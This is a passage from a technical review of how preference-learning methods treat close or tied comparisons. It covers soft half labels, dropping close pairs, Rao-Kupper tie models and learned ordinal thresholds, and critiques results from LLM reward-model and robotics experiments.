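The table shows the benefit of finer labels for one pair. Liu and colleagues extend it to whole reward models using Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a class of models can fit noise. To compute it for a dataset of n pairs, flip a coin for each pair and record the result εᵢ as +1 or −1. Then search a class of models for the one whose losses on the pairs best match the coin flips, and average the result over all possible flips and datasets:

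Rad = E[ sup over h of (1/n) Σ εᵢ ℓ(Zᵢ, hᵢ) ]

Here h is a model in the class, hᵢ is its prediction for pair i, ℓ is the loss, and "sup" means the largest value that any model in the class can reach or approach. Liu and colleagues include a standard result, for suitably bounded losses, that limits the loss on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies:

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2 Rad + √(ln(1/δ) / n)

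The label matters even in a small example where people split evenly on one pair and the class has only two models, one that predicts a 90% preference for A and one that predicts 10%. With a hard label, one model has a loss of 2.30 and the other 0.11. If the coin gives +1, the search picks the larger loss, 2.30. If it gives −1, the loss counts as negative, so the search picks the smaller one, 0.11. The average is (2.30 − 0.11) / 2 = 1.10. With a half label, both models have a loss of 1.20, so the choice of model makes no difference and the average is (1.20 − 1.20) / 2 = 0.

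The general proof starts from the fact that coarse labels are fine labels with extra noise. For example, the judge in the fine-label case answers 0.5 with probability 0.84 and 1 with probability 0.16. If we replace each 0.5 with a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, we get 1 with probability 0.16 + 0.42 = 0.58, exactly as with the hard-label judge. If Z is the fine label and Z′ the coarse one, then E[Z′ | Z] = Z.

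For a fixed prediction, cross-entropy is a straight-line function of the label. For fixed coin flips, the sum inside the definition is therefore also linear in the labels, and taking the largest value over many linear functions gives a convex function, which curves upwards. Call it F. Jensen's inequality states that adding noise to the input of a convex function cannot lower its average value:

E[F(Z′) | Z] ≥ F(E[Z′ | Z]) = F(Z)

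Averaging both sides over the labels and coin flips gives Rad(Z′) ≥ Rad(Z). The search chooses its model based on the labels, so it can fit any noise they contain, and coarse labels contain more noise. The same argument applies to DPO with cross-entropy, but not to the geometric loss, −ln σ((2y − 1)d), because that loss is not linear in y.

### What changes when labels are biased

The theorem is useful because any two sets of unbiased labels have the same expected loss for every model, so using the finer set reduces noise without changing the target. Biased labels change the target. The bound still limits the gap between the training loss and the loss on new pairs, but only if the new labels have the same bias. For example, if every label is 0.5, a reward model that cannot rank anything does equally well on training pairs and new pairs.

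The effect of the bias depends on where in the band a pair lies. At a true rate of 58%, a model that predicts 50% has an expected loss 0.013 per vote higher than one that predicts 58%. At 74%, the difference is 0.12, about nine times as large. A flat 0.5 is therefore a reasonable approximation near the middle of the band, and graded values matter most near its edges. Finer labels improved the reward models in experiments by Liu and colleagues, but the simulated judges satisfied the condition by design, so those gains don't show what happens with biased labels.

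Liu and colleagues also apply the theorem to labels from a trained model, such as those in the Fudan rule. The theorem holds for these labels if they would be right on average over repeated draws of the training votes and repeated training runs. This is possible even if each label leans towards the vote that the model trained on. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and the model's label is 0.72 if the recorded vote was for A and 0.42 if it was for B. The average label is then 0.6 × 0.72 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.60, which matches the share of people who prefer A. The label's standard deviation is 0.15, compared with 0.49 for the vote itself.

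This kind of circularity leaves some of the original noise in the labels but doesn't change the target, whereas an error shared by the models does. If all ten models overrate long responses and give this pair 0.7 regardless of the vote, the label has no variance but is still wrong by 0.1. Averaging more models would not reveal the error, so a designer who relies on model-generated labels needs fresh human votes on at least a sample of the pairs.

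## Dropping close pairs or modelling ties instead

A designer who doesn't trust any label for a close pair can leave the pair out. Meta did this for Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Annotators graded the strength of each preference on four levels, and Meta discarded the pairs with the two weakest grades.

The argument for dropping close pairs is that a reward model learns little from them. In HH-RLHF, the labels on the closest pairs agreed with GPT-4's labels only slightly more often than chance, yet hard labels give such pairs large gradients. Dropping the pairs removes those gradients, and the designer doesn't have to choose soft labels for them.

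Dropping close pairs shrinks the dataset. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17.0% of pairs in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, had identical quality scores, and that users had declared a tie in 29.4% of a set of Chatbot Arena conversations. A rule like Llama 3's removes weak preferences as well as ties. Dropping close pairs also removes any penalty for a reward model that gives two near-identical responses very different scores.

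A second objection is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, votes on close pairs are the most informative. The information one vote gives about the reward difference is proportional to p(1 − p), the curvature of the loss. With 100 votes, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.2 when the rewards are equal and 0.75 when they differ by 4. Nearly everyone picks the better option when the difference is large, so a difference of 3 (95% agreement) is hard to tell from one of 5 (99%).

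This argument relies on the votes favoring the better response, however slightly. If tired judges click the first response whenever two look alike, those votes contain no information about the rewards, and the formula doesn't apply.

### Two results that seem to conflict

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studied how to spend a limited annotation budget when a model trains on preferences over several rounds. Annotating small-margin pairs generally worked better than annotating large-margin or random pairs, which is evidence against dropping close pairs.

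Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, found the opposite with existing labels. They recorded each pair's loss over several passes through the data and sorted the pairs into three groups. Robust pairs had a consistently low loss. Non-robust pairs had a high loss, and the reward model usually ranked them against their labels. The loss on ambiguous pairs fluctuated widely, and the model's predictions for them were nearly random.

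The researchers trained reward models on each group and on the full dataset, then used each reward model to train a language model. They used GPT-4 to compare the language models' responses with reference answers.

| Reward model trained on | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Robust pairs | 40.7% / 37.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 18.0% / 17.7% |
| Full dataset | 32.0% / 43.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 39.0% / 20.7% |
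| Non-robust pairs | 20.3% / 49.7% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 46.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous pairs | 25.3% / 27.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 58.7% / 18.0% |

Training on the robust subset, which was half the size of the full dataset, gave better results than training on all the data, so discarding data can help. Training on the ambiguous pairs alone gave the highest loss rate on helpfulness and the lowest win rate on harmlessness.

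The experiment doesn't isolate close pairs, though. Zhang, Jing and colleagues defined ambiguity by the model's training loss, not by asking judges. They did look through the ambiguous subset and found a number of pairs that people would struggle to tell apart. Each of the three subsets held half the dataset, so they must overlap. The robust subset also excludes probable labelling mistakes, which may account for much of its advantage.

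The two results are compatible if the value of a close pair depends on how its label was obtained. A careful new judgement can improve the model if its prediction for that pair is uncertain, while an old and possibly arbitrary judgement mostly adds noise. A designer who can collect more votes should therefore probably get them for close pairs before discarding any of those pairs.

### Filtering by loss

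The same paper proposes a filter called Collaborative Reward Modeling, which trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs on which it has the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. The remaining 20% or 30% of the batch goes unused. Each epoch starts with the pairs that have the largest reward margins, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

A filter like this removes mislabelled pairs before close ones. With hard labels and the average scores that Wang and colleagues report, the home-address pair has a loss of 0.0001, the running pair 0.69 and the mislabelled pair about studying 5.86. The filter would remove the running pair only if the batch had too few pairs with a higher loss to fill the quota.

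On the original labels, the filter raised average accuracy over five tests from 72.6% to 76.9%. With 20% of the training labels flipped at random, it scored 74.2%, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training. With 40% flipped, the filter scored 68.2% and ordinary training 62.8%. A reward-model version of conservative DPO, presumably with one fixed amount of label smoothing, scored 72.6% on the original labels, 69.9% with 20% flipped and 61.9% with 40% flipped.

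Dropping pairs therefore beat smoothing all labels equally, but random flips affect easy pairs as often as close ones, and the experiments did not test a half label for close pairs. Using two models also helped. At the 40% noise level, a single model filtering by its own loss reached 67.6% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 74.4% for two models.

### Asking clearer questions

A team that collects its own judgements can try to avoid close pairs instead of collecting and then discarding them. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. If a judge finds two clips too similar to compare, the method leaves the pair out of the reward model's training but still uses the judge's answer to choose later queries.

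It does so by training a network to map each clip to a point in space. One loss pushes two clips apart if a judge could choose between them and pulls them together if not. On its own, this loss could collapse many ambiguous clips onto a single point, so a second loss uses which clip the judge preferred. For two pairs that judges decided, it moves the two preferred clips closer together and the two rejected clips closer together, relative to the distances between preferred and rejected clips. Since any two decided pairs can be combined, a small dataset provides many training examples.

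The method then estimates how often judges could decide at each distance between clips. If they decided 80% of earlier pairs at one distance, the decided share minus the skipped share is 0.6, and the decided share divided by the skipped share is 4. At a distance where they decided 50%, these measures are 0 and 1. The method rescales the two measures, averages them, and uses the result to favour distances where judges can usually choose. Among the remaining pairs, it picks those on which several reward models' predictions differ most.

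Mu and colleagues tested this with a simulated judge at skip rates of 0.5 and 0.7. The judge skips more pairs at the higher rate. The table shows average success rates across seven robot-arm tasks. MR is a basic reward-learning method, and OPRL had the best average among the alternatives.

| Method | Skip rate 0.5 | Skip rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| OPRL | 45.7% | 40.3% |
| CLARIFY | 57.8% | 54.6% |

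The higher skip rate lowered every method's average, but not its success on every task. OPRL's success at opening a drawer fell from 72.7% to 46.5%, while its success at turning a dial rose from 57.3% to 63.4%. Results also varied a lot between training runs. CLARIFY's advantage over OPRL, 12 to 14 points, is larger than the effect of the skip rate, so query selection may matter more than how often judges decline to answer. Comparing two skip rates doesn't show how much skipping lowers performance in total, or whether half labels on the skipped pairs would have recovered any of the loss.

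### Giving ties their own probability

Another option is to keep ties and treat them as a third outcome. Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model in this way in 1967 by adding a parameter λ, which is at least 1. With d = r(A) − r(B) as before:

P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + λe^r(B)) = σ(d − ln λ)

P(B wins) = e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + λe^r(A)) = σ(−d − ln λ)

P(tie) = (λ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

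The three probabilities add up to 1. If λ is 1, ties are impossible and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. If λ is 3 and the rewards are equal, A wins 25% of the time, B wins 25% and the judge declares a tie 50% of the time. If λ is still 3 but A's reward is higher by 2, the rates are about 71% for A, 25% for a tie and 4% for B.

The parameter λ sets the width of an ambiguity band. The formulas above describe a judge who perceives the reward difference with logistic random error and declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is smaller than ln λ in either direction. The band's half-width is therefore ln λ, or 1.10 when λ is 3. The error blurs the edge of the band, so a pair with a true difference of 1.10 in A's favour has a 40% chance of a tie, a 50% chance of a win for A and a 10% chance of a win for B.

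A designer can choose λ by hand, like the widths discussed earlier, or learn it along with the rewards. When two options have equal rewards, the formulas give a tie rate of (λ − 1) / (λ + 1), so training on many ties between similar options raises λ. The Chatbot Arena tie rate of 29.4% would require a λ of 1.83 if every pair had equal rewards, and a higher λ if some did not.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues used the same model in robotics. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), they let people answer "about equal" when comparing two robot movements, and they call ln λ the minimum perceivable difference.

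The model assumes that only the reward difference affects how often people declare a tie. If the difficulty of the question matters too, as in the arenas that Tang and colleagues studied, a single λ will be too high for some questions and too low for others.

### One reward difference under three treatments

Unlike half labels, tie models can represent ties that are not transitive. In the earlier example with three segments, a judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers C to A. Half labels led to a 68% predicted preference within each tied pair. With ln λ = 10 and neighbouring rewards 6.7 apart, the Rao-Kupper model gives each of the three recorded answers a probability of about 97%.

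With λ = 3 and d = 2, however, tie models give a tie a larger gradient than a half label does, +0.67 compared with +0.38. A win for A also has a larger gradient in magnitude, −0.29 compared with −0.12 for an ordinary hard label, because its loss is −ln σ(d − ln λ), a margin loss with a margin of ln λ.

The reward differences also vary among the three ways of handling ties. Suppose judges follow the Rao-Kupper model with λ = 3, and a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to a very large number of their answers to each pair.

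| True difference | Ties labelled 0.5 | Ties dropped | Tie model with the correct λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 5.05 | 4 |

Half labels shrink the learned differences, while dropping ties exaggerates them. For example, when the true difference is 2, A wins 94% of the comparisons left after ties are dropped, so the model learns a difference of 2.80. The order of the two options is correct in every column.

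*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that forcing a choice shrinks the learned reward difference by the same amount as the half labels in the table. The paper assumes that judges who would have declared a tie pick a response at random when they have to choose. The average label is then P(A wins) + ½P(tie), which is also the average when every tie is labelled 0.5. The learned difference is too small by at most ln((1 + λ²) / 2λ), or 0.51 when λ is 3. Half labels remove the randomness of the forced choices but not this bias.

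The shrinkage is a bias only if the reward difference should measure the quality difference that people perceive, in which case the tie model is correct. If the reward difference should predict how people would choose when they have to pick, the half-label column is correct and the tie model overstates the difference. Either way, a designer can offset most of the shrinkage by giving the reward more weight in policy training.

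### Tie models against forced choice

Liu, Ge and Zhu first tested the tie model on simulated data with known rewards. It estimated reward differences slightly more accurately than Bradley-Terry did with forced choices. Its average error was lower by 0.021 at λ = 2 and by 0.035 at λ = 10.

For real data, the researchers used HH-RLHF, which has no recorded ties, and asked two language models whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Llama 3 labelled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 labelled 3,553. The researchers then trained language models directly on the labels, as in DPO. They varied the share of tied pairs in the training data and set λ to 5 by hand. The version that models ties beat ordinary DPO more often as the share of ties grew, and its advantage was clearest when every pair was a tie.

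That last result arises because DPO starts with every reward difference at zero, where a tie has no gradient, so a model trained only on ties never changes. The comparison is therefore between an untouched model and one trained on near-arbitrary choices. It is good evidence that training on forced choices for tied pairs does harm, but dropping the pairs or labelling them 0.5 would have produced the same untouched model.

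The paper also proposes a correction for datasets without recorded ties, which subtracts the (negative) bias from the model's reward difference before computing the loss. At λ = 5, the accuracy of a small model rose from 53.3% to 60.4%, and a larger model won 55.8% or 53.7% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO, depending on the judge. But the correction as described shifts the learned reward difference in the wrong direction. For a true difference of 2 and λ = 3, training would settle at 1.28, further from the truth than the uncorrected 1.61. Either the code differs from the description or the gains have another cause.

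Guo and colleagues apply the Rao-Kupper model to DPO under the name TODO, and write α for ln λ. They also set α by hand, usually at 0.5. At that value, two responses with equal rewards have a 24% chance of a tie and a 38% chance of a win for each side. A tie would never be the most likely outcome, because that requires λ to be above 2 and here it is about 1.65.

In the main experiments, every training set had 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0% to 30% were ties. DPO had to treat one response in each tied pair as better. The trained models answered the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, and GPT-4 scored their answers out of 10.

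| Share of ties | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: TODO | Llama 3: DPO | Llama 3: TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. With Mistral, its lead was largest when the data contained no ties. The tie formula isn't used in that case, so the gain must come from the margin on decided pairs or from chance. Replacing decided pairs with ties also lowered Mistral's scores under both methods, which suggests that ties are less useful than clear preferences even when the model treats them correctly.

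A second set of experiments is more relevant to soft labels. The text gives α = 0.5 for that comparison, but the TODO results exactly match those that Guo and colleagues report elsewhere for α = 0.1. At α = 0.1, the loss for decided pairs is almost the ordinary hard-label loss, and the gradient for a tie is almost exactly twice that of a half label. For example, at d = 2 the tie's gradient is 0.761, and twice the half label's gradient is 0.762. These runs are therefore close to a test of half labels with double weight.

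| Method and data | UltraFeedback accuracy | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no ties | 76.40% | 5.94 | 77.47% | 5.50 |
| DPO, ties as forced choices | 75.00% | 5.55 | 76.33% | 5.71 |
| TODO at α = 0.1, with ties | 76.40% | 5.96 | 78.47% | 5.83 |

The near-half labels did better than forced choices on all four measures. They matched training without ties on UltraFeedback and beat it on Chatbot Arena. Differences of one or two points are small for this kind of test, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points on the 1,500-pair UltraFeedback test set used in the main experiments.

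*When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) proposes letting annotators declare a tie when they can't distinguish two responses, and sorts the ties into "both good" and "both bad", a distinction that a half label can't record. With ties modelled properly, labels from small language models reportedly produced better-aligned systems than forced choices by large models or human experts. This supports giving judges a way to abstain, but because the main comparison is with forced choice, it doesn't show whether a tie model is better than a half label on the same ties.

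### Learning several thresholds

Datasets often record how strong a preference is, and the same idea extends to more than three possible answers. Afsharrad and colleagues use an ordered logit model, a standard tool for survey answers, with three thresholds in each direction for a scale that runs from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better". The smallest threshold corresponds to ln λ, and the others separate slight preferences from stronger ones.

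For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and A's reward is higher by 1. The model then predicts these answers:

- a tie, 20%
- A slightly better, 24%
- A better, 26%
- A significantly better, 12%
- B better to any degree, 18%

Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together to lower the negative log probability of the recorded answer, so the designer doesn't have to assign a number to "slightly better" in advance.

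This can let the rewards and thresholds grow without limit, as the three-segment example illustrates. Setting ln λ to 10 gave each recorded answer a probability of 97%, and increasing ln λ and the rewards in proportion would raise it further. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that whenever the model can place every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum. They add a penalty on the squared thresholds to stop the growth. They tested penalty weights from 0 to 10, and the best value ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the model and dataset.

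The paper directly compares its method with soft labels that assign a fixed value to each grade, as Apple did. The researchers trained three language models as reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another collection of pairs with a known better answer. The table shows the version with the same thresholds in both directions.

| Dataset and base model | RM-Bench: soft labels | RM-Bench: learned thresholds | RewardBench: soft labels | RewardBench: learned thresholds |
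|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 58.8% | 65.1% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 53.5% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.7% | 63.7% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.1% | 67.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 58.3% | 60.1% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 58.7% | 61.5% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

Learned thresholds beat soft labels in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and by an average of 4.3 points over all 12. This is the best evidence for learned thresholds, but each result comes from a single training run. The paper also describes a search over settings for the thresholds but not over the soft-label values. A more flexible version of the same model, with separate thresholds in each direction, beat soft labels in six of the 12 comparisons. If learning the thresholds were the main source of the improvement, that version should have beaten soft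 labels in most comparisons.

A model with learned thresholds should also be better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time. The researchers fitted thresholds to the soft-label model after training, and its predictions were right 12.9% of the time. That is below the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven grades at random, so the later fitting probably didn't work properly, and the true gap is likely to be smaller.

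On RewardBench, the learned thresholds reduced the number of errors from 433 with ordinary hard labels to 282. The average reward gap on the wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Some of the drop in the gap must come from the penalty, which keeps all the model's rewards on a smaller scale.

A clearer advantage is that thresholds, unlike a fixed table of soft labels, can adapt to how annotators use the scale. When the researchers shifted every label by one grade, the RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on the original labels.

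### Are soft-label values ad hoc?

Afsharrad and colleagues call soft-label values ad hoc. They argue that the value of 0.65 for "negligibly better" doesn't follow from any account of how people grade responses, and that designers have to choose new values whenever the grades change. An earlier paper on ordinal feedback, by Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), gave two reasons for not modelling ties. The first is that a reward model is meant to score responses, so it doesn't need to predict when a judge will declare a tie. The second is that modelling ties adds another parameter, λ, to tune.

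| Question | For modelling ties | For soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the numbers come from? | Training fits the thresholds to the data | The designer can define them as shares of people, or measure them |
| What needs tuning? | The soft-label value of every grade | λ, or the penalty on the thresholds |
| Is predicting ties useful? | It uses information that judges provide | The policy trains only on the scores |

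The criticism that soft labels are ad hoc is fair for Apple's hand-picked values. It is much weaker for vote shares, or for grades that the instructions define as a percentage of people, because those numbers estimate the preference probability that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A label of 0.5 for a tie is also justified if people who declare a tie would split evenly when forced to choose, which a designer can check.

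The complaint about tuning applies to both approaches. Liu, Ge and Zhu set λ by hand, as do Guo and colleagues, and the choice matters. With α at 0.8, TODO's training diverged on UltraFeedback data without ties, and at 1.2 it diverged on three of the four datasets. Learning the thresholds avoids choosing them directly but requires choosing a penalty weight.

Liu, Pan and colleagues are right that the policy never uses λ. A tie model is still worthwhile if it produces better scores, but the table of reward differences suggests that it mostly changes their scale. It should help most where half labels conflict with clear preferences, as in datasets with long chains of near-equal responses. Half labels need no extra parameters, and the results so far don't show that a tie model would do better on a dataset with occasional ties.

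## Experiments in simulated control and robotics

In a simulated control task, the experimenter knows the true reward, and so can measure exactly which pairs are close in reward and how well a trained agent performs. Lee and colleagues used this in B-Pref to compare several simulated judges. They trained agents on two walking tasks, the two-legged Walker and the four-legged Quadruped, and on two robot-arm tasks, Button Press and Sweep Into.

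The experiments used two learning algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE lets the agent explore before it receives any feedback, so the first clips are varied, and rescores all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. Each combination of judge, task and algorithm was run ten times. On the walking tasks, a score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

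The Oracle judge always prefers the segment with the higher true return, however small the difference. The Equal judge does the same, except that it labels the pair 0.5 when the difference falls within B-Pref's ambiguity band.

On Quadruped, agents did better with the Equal judge than with the Oracle. This is surprising because the Oracle's hard labels are all correct, while the Equal judge's half labels remove true information about which segment is better. One possible reason is that hard labels keep widening the learned gap between segments that earn, for example, 40 and 41, when a gap of zero would be closer to the truth. The Equal judge probably gave many half labels, because all the agents selected queries by disagreement, which favours close pairs.

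Lee and colleagues claim this advantage for "hard environments like Quadruped" and name no other example. Across the benchmark, they report only that both algorithms did fairly well with judges whose labels were always correct and often did poorly with judges who made errors. This does not show that half labels helped on the other three tasks.

A third judge, Skip, also beat the Oracle on Quadruped. Lee and colleagues describe it in their results as skipping similar pairs, but in their algorithm it skips pairs in which neither segment reaches a minimum return. Its success therefore doesn't show whether skipping similar pairs works as well as labelling them 0.5.

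### Query selection and label smoothing

Also in Quadruped, with PEBBLE, the Equal judge and a budget of 2,000 queries, uncertain queries drew more ties but led to higher returns. Selecting pairs to cover a wide range of behaviour did no better than picking them at random. Every selection method used the same labelling rule, so these results are evidence that uncertain pairs are worth asking about even when many answers are ties, but not that those pairs would have been less useful with hard labels.

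Lee and colleagues tested label smoothing on Walker, with 500 queries and five runs, using a judge that reverses 10% of its answers at random. Smoothing improved results only marginally. Their formula, 0.9y + 0.05, also smoothed the labels too little for this judge. It turns a label of 1 into 0.95, but the judge's expected label when A is better is 0.9. The judge was equally likely to err on easy and close pairs, so the test provides little evidence about how smoothing handles ambiguity.

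### The comparison B-Pref left out

The Oracle is a poor model of a person because its hard labels are always correct near the decision boundary, where people's are least reliable. The Equal judge is also idealised, because it uses the true returns and so labels a pair as a tie exactly when the two returns are close.

B-Pref does include a judge, Stoc, whose errors are concentrated on pairs with nearly equal returns. Stoc prefers A with probability σ(D), where D is A's true return minus B's, so it picks the worse segment 27% of the time when the returns differ by 1, 12% when they differ by 2, and 5% when they differ by 3. In the earlier example of an agent with an average return of 600, B-Pref's band had a half-width of 3. If all small differences were equally common, about 93% of Stoc's errors would fall inside that band.

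Running the Stoc judge with and without the tie rule would directly compare half labels with unreliable hard labels. The benchmark's code allows this combination, but Lee and colleagues did not run it.

Later work has kept the tie rule without filling this gap. *RIME* (2024) reuses the Equal judge, and *To Go Far, Go Together* (August 2026) still used B-Pref's imperfections, all in combination. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted the imperfections to simulated users who label single segments good or bad, with a cut-off at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each label received one of five imperfections at random, including the tie rule, so the results don't isolate the tie rule's effect. Many studies don't model imperfect judges. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most of the earlier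 methods it reviews, including PEBBLE, assume a perfect judge.

### Keeping or dropping exact ties

*RENEW* (2026) isolates the choice between labelling ties 0.5 and leaving them out. It trains a world model, which predicts what happens in an environment, rather than a reward model. A simulated judge compares two predicted sequences and prefers the one with the smaller error, or declares a tie if the errors are identical. Labelling a tie 0.5 pushes the model towards giving both sequences equal probability.

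The experiments tested both options with RENEW and a simpler baseline on a maze and two puzzles, using 10,000 labels and five runs. The table gives the final prediction error (lower is better) with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Method | Ties dropped | Ties labelled 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Baseline | 0.023 ± 0.002 | 0.021 ± 0.001 |
| Maze | RENEW | 0.022 ± 0.002 | 0.022 ± 0.001 |
| Sliding puzzle | Baseline | 1.26 ± 0.03 | 1.27 ± 0.02 |
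| Sliding puzzle | RENEW | 1.32 ± 0.07 | 1.27 ± 0.07 |
| Sokoban | Baseline | 0.115 ± 0.025 | 0.086 ± 0.018 |
| Sokoban | RENEW | 0.078 ± 0.020 | 0.085 ± 0.025 |

The intervals overlap in every row, and neither dropping ties nor giving them a half label is consistently ahead. The researchers drop ties by default because they consider the half label's gradient uninformative, but they conclude that the choice matters little. The ties in this experiment are exact, so a half label is as accurate here as it can be. The experiment doesn't test hard labels on the ties or a wider band, which would also include pairs with small real differences.

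### What people do differently

In their human test of CLARIFY, Mu and colleagues found that people's labels become clearer and more accurate as the difference in return between clips grows. But people also disagree with the simulator's reward for reasons unrelated to how close the returns are. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true return displayed above it. For one kind of comparison, most preferred the clip with the lower return, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy.

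Volunteers had a key for "equal" but were instructed to avoid it and to consult the displayed return when they couldn't decide. Some of the hard labels on close pairs may therefore reflect the simulator's reward rather than the volunteers' judgement, so a study of ambiguous labels would need to hide the returns.

### Sliders and three-way choices

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people compare two robot movements using a slider that recorded how strongly they preferred one. It ran from −1 (a strong preference for one movement) through 0 (no preference) to 1 (a strong preference for the other). The researchers compared the slider with a choice between A, B and "About Equal". Both methods let people report a tie, so the user studies compare graded answers with three-way answers rather than with forced choices. In simulation, the researchers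 also tested a strict forced choice, which did slightly worse than the three-way version.

The slider model assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the reward difference until the slider reaches one end. A position of 0.5 therefore means half the difference needed to reach the end, not a 75% chance of preferring A. Converting a position s into a soft label with y = (1 + s)/2 would distort these differences. Positions of 0.5 and 0.9 would become labels of 0.75 and 0.95, and training would settle on reward differences of 1.10 and 2.94. The second difference would be 2.7 times the first, although under the slider model it should be only 1.8 times as large.

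Wilde and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the reward directly from the slider model. In a simulated driving task with ten features, they ran each method 284 times with 20 questions per run. They measured alignment, the cosine similarity between the learned and true feature weights, where 1 is a perfect match. The slider raised alignment by about 0.1 whether the system picked questions at random or with either of two more informative methods.

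This simulation produced three-way answers by rounding slider answers to −1, 0 or 1, so the simulated person usually answered "About Equal" when a preference was weaker than half the slider's range. This rounding discards a lot of information, which probably explains some of the slider's advantage. The advantage was smaller in an easier driving task with four features.

In two user studies, people taught a robot to serve a drink the way they liked, judging features such as its choice of drink, route and speed. Each person answered ten questions with each method. The 18 participants in the first study answered random questions, and the 14 in the second answered questions chosen to be informative. The table gives means with standard errors.

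| Measure | Random: slider | Random: three-way | Informative: slider | Informative: three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of ten new slider answers | −36.2 ± 2.2 | −51.2 ± 3.5 | −28.8 ± 1.3 | −46.0 ± 3.1 |
| Rating of the learned movement (1–5) | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 3.9 ± 0.2 | 4.5 ± 0.2 | 4.2 ± 0.3 |
| Ease of answering (1–5) | 3.8 ± 0.2 | 4.5 ± 0.2 | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 4.6 ± 0.2 |

The first row measures how well the learned model predicted further answers from the same person (higher is better). Models trained on slider answers scored clearly higher than those trained on three-way answers in both studies (p < 0.001). But the slider has 21 positions, in steps of 0.1, and guessing uniformly among them would score −30.4 with natural logarithms. The three-way models did much worse than that, and the slider models did slightly better in one study and worse in the other.

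The three-way models must therefore have made confident but wrong predictions about where people would put the slider, though they could still have been right about which movement people preferred. Wilde and colleagues repeated part of the first study's analysis with a test set of half slider answers and half three-way answers, and the slider models still performed better. This makes it less likely that their advantage came only from familiarity with the slider, but half of the test still depended on exact positions.

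Participants' ratings of the resulting movements did not differ significantly between the methods. Average ratings were already around 4 out of 5, and the researchers suggest that ten questions of either kind were enough for this task. Participants found the three-way choice easier to use.

### Ratings from fifty people

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) tests something closer to the comparison missing from B-Pref. It uses an existing dataset in which 50 people each watched an agent learn three visual games (Bowling, Find Treasure, and Hide and Seek) and rated it continuously from −1 to 1. People's standards drifted during a session, and they could rate very similar behaviour very differently at different times.

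Ji and Chen therefore compared only ratings given close together. They took ten consecutive ratings, covering five seconds, and turned them into 45 pairs. If two ratings differed by less than 0.1, which is 5% of the full range, the pair received a label of 0.5. For example, ratings of 0.40 and 0.45 would produce a label of 0.5, while ratings of 0.40 and 0.55 would produce a hard label. They trained a separate reward model for each person and used it to guide the agent after that person had stopped rating.

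When Ji and Chen removed the band, so that even tiny differences in rating became hard labels, the agents' performance dropped noticeably. They attribute the drop to the reward model fitting noise in the ratings. Unlike the Oracle's labels, these hard labels contained real human inconsistency near the boundary, so the drop is better evidence for half labels than the Quadruped result.

The experiment used only the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, and it used the same band width for all of them. Ji and Chen also didn't try dropping the close pairs, which might have worked equally well. The ties came from subtracting ratings, so nobody directly said that two clips were equally good.

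The band didn't make up for poor feedback either. With feedback from the 15 high scorers, the method did better on all three games than GUIDE, an earlier approach that trains a model to predict the raw ratings. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE on Find Treasure.

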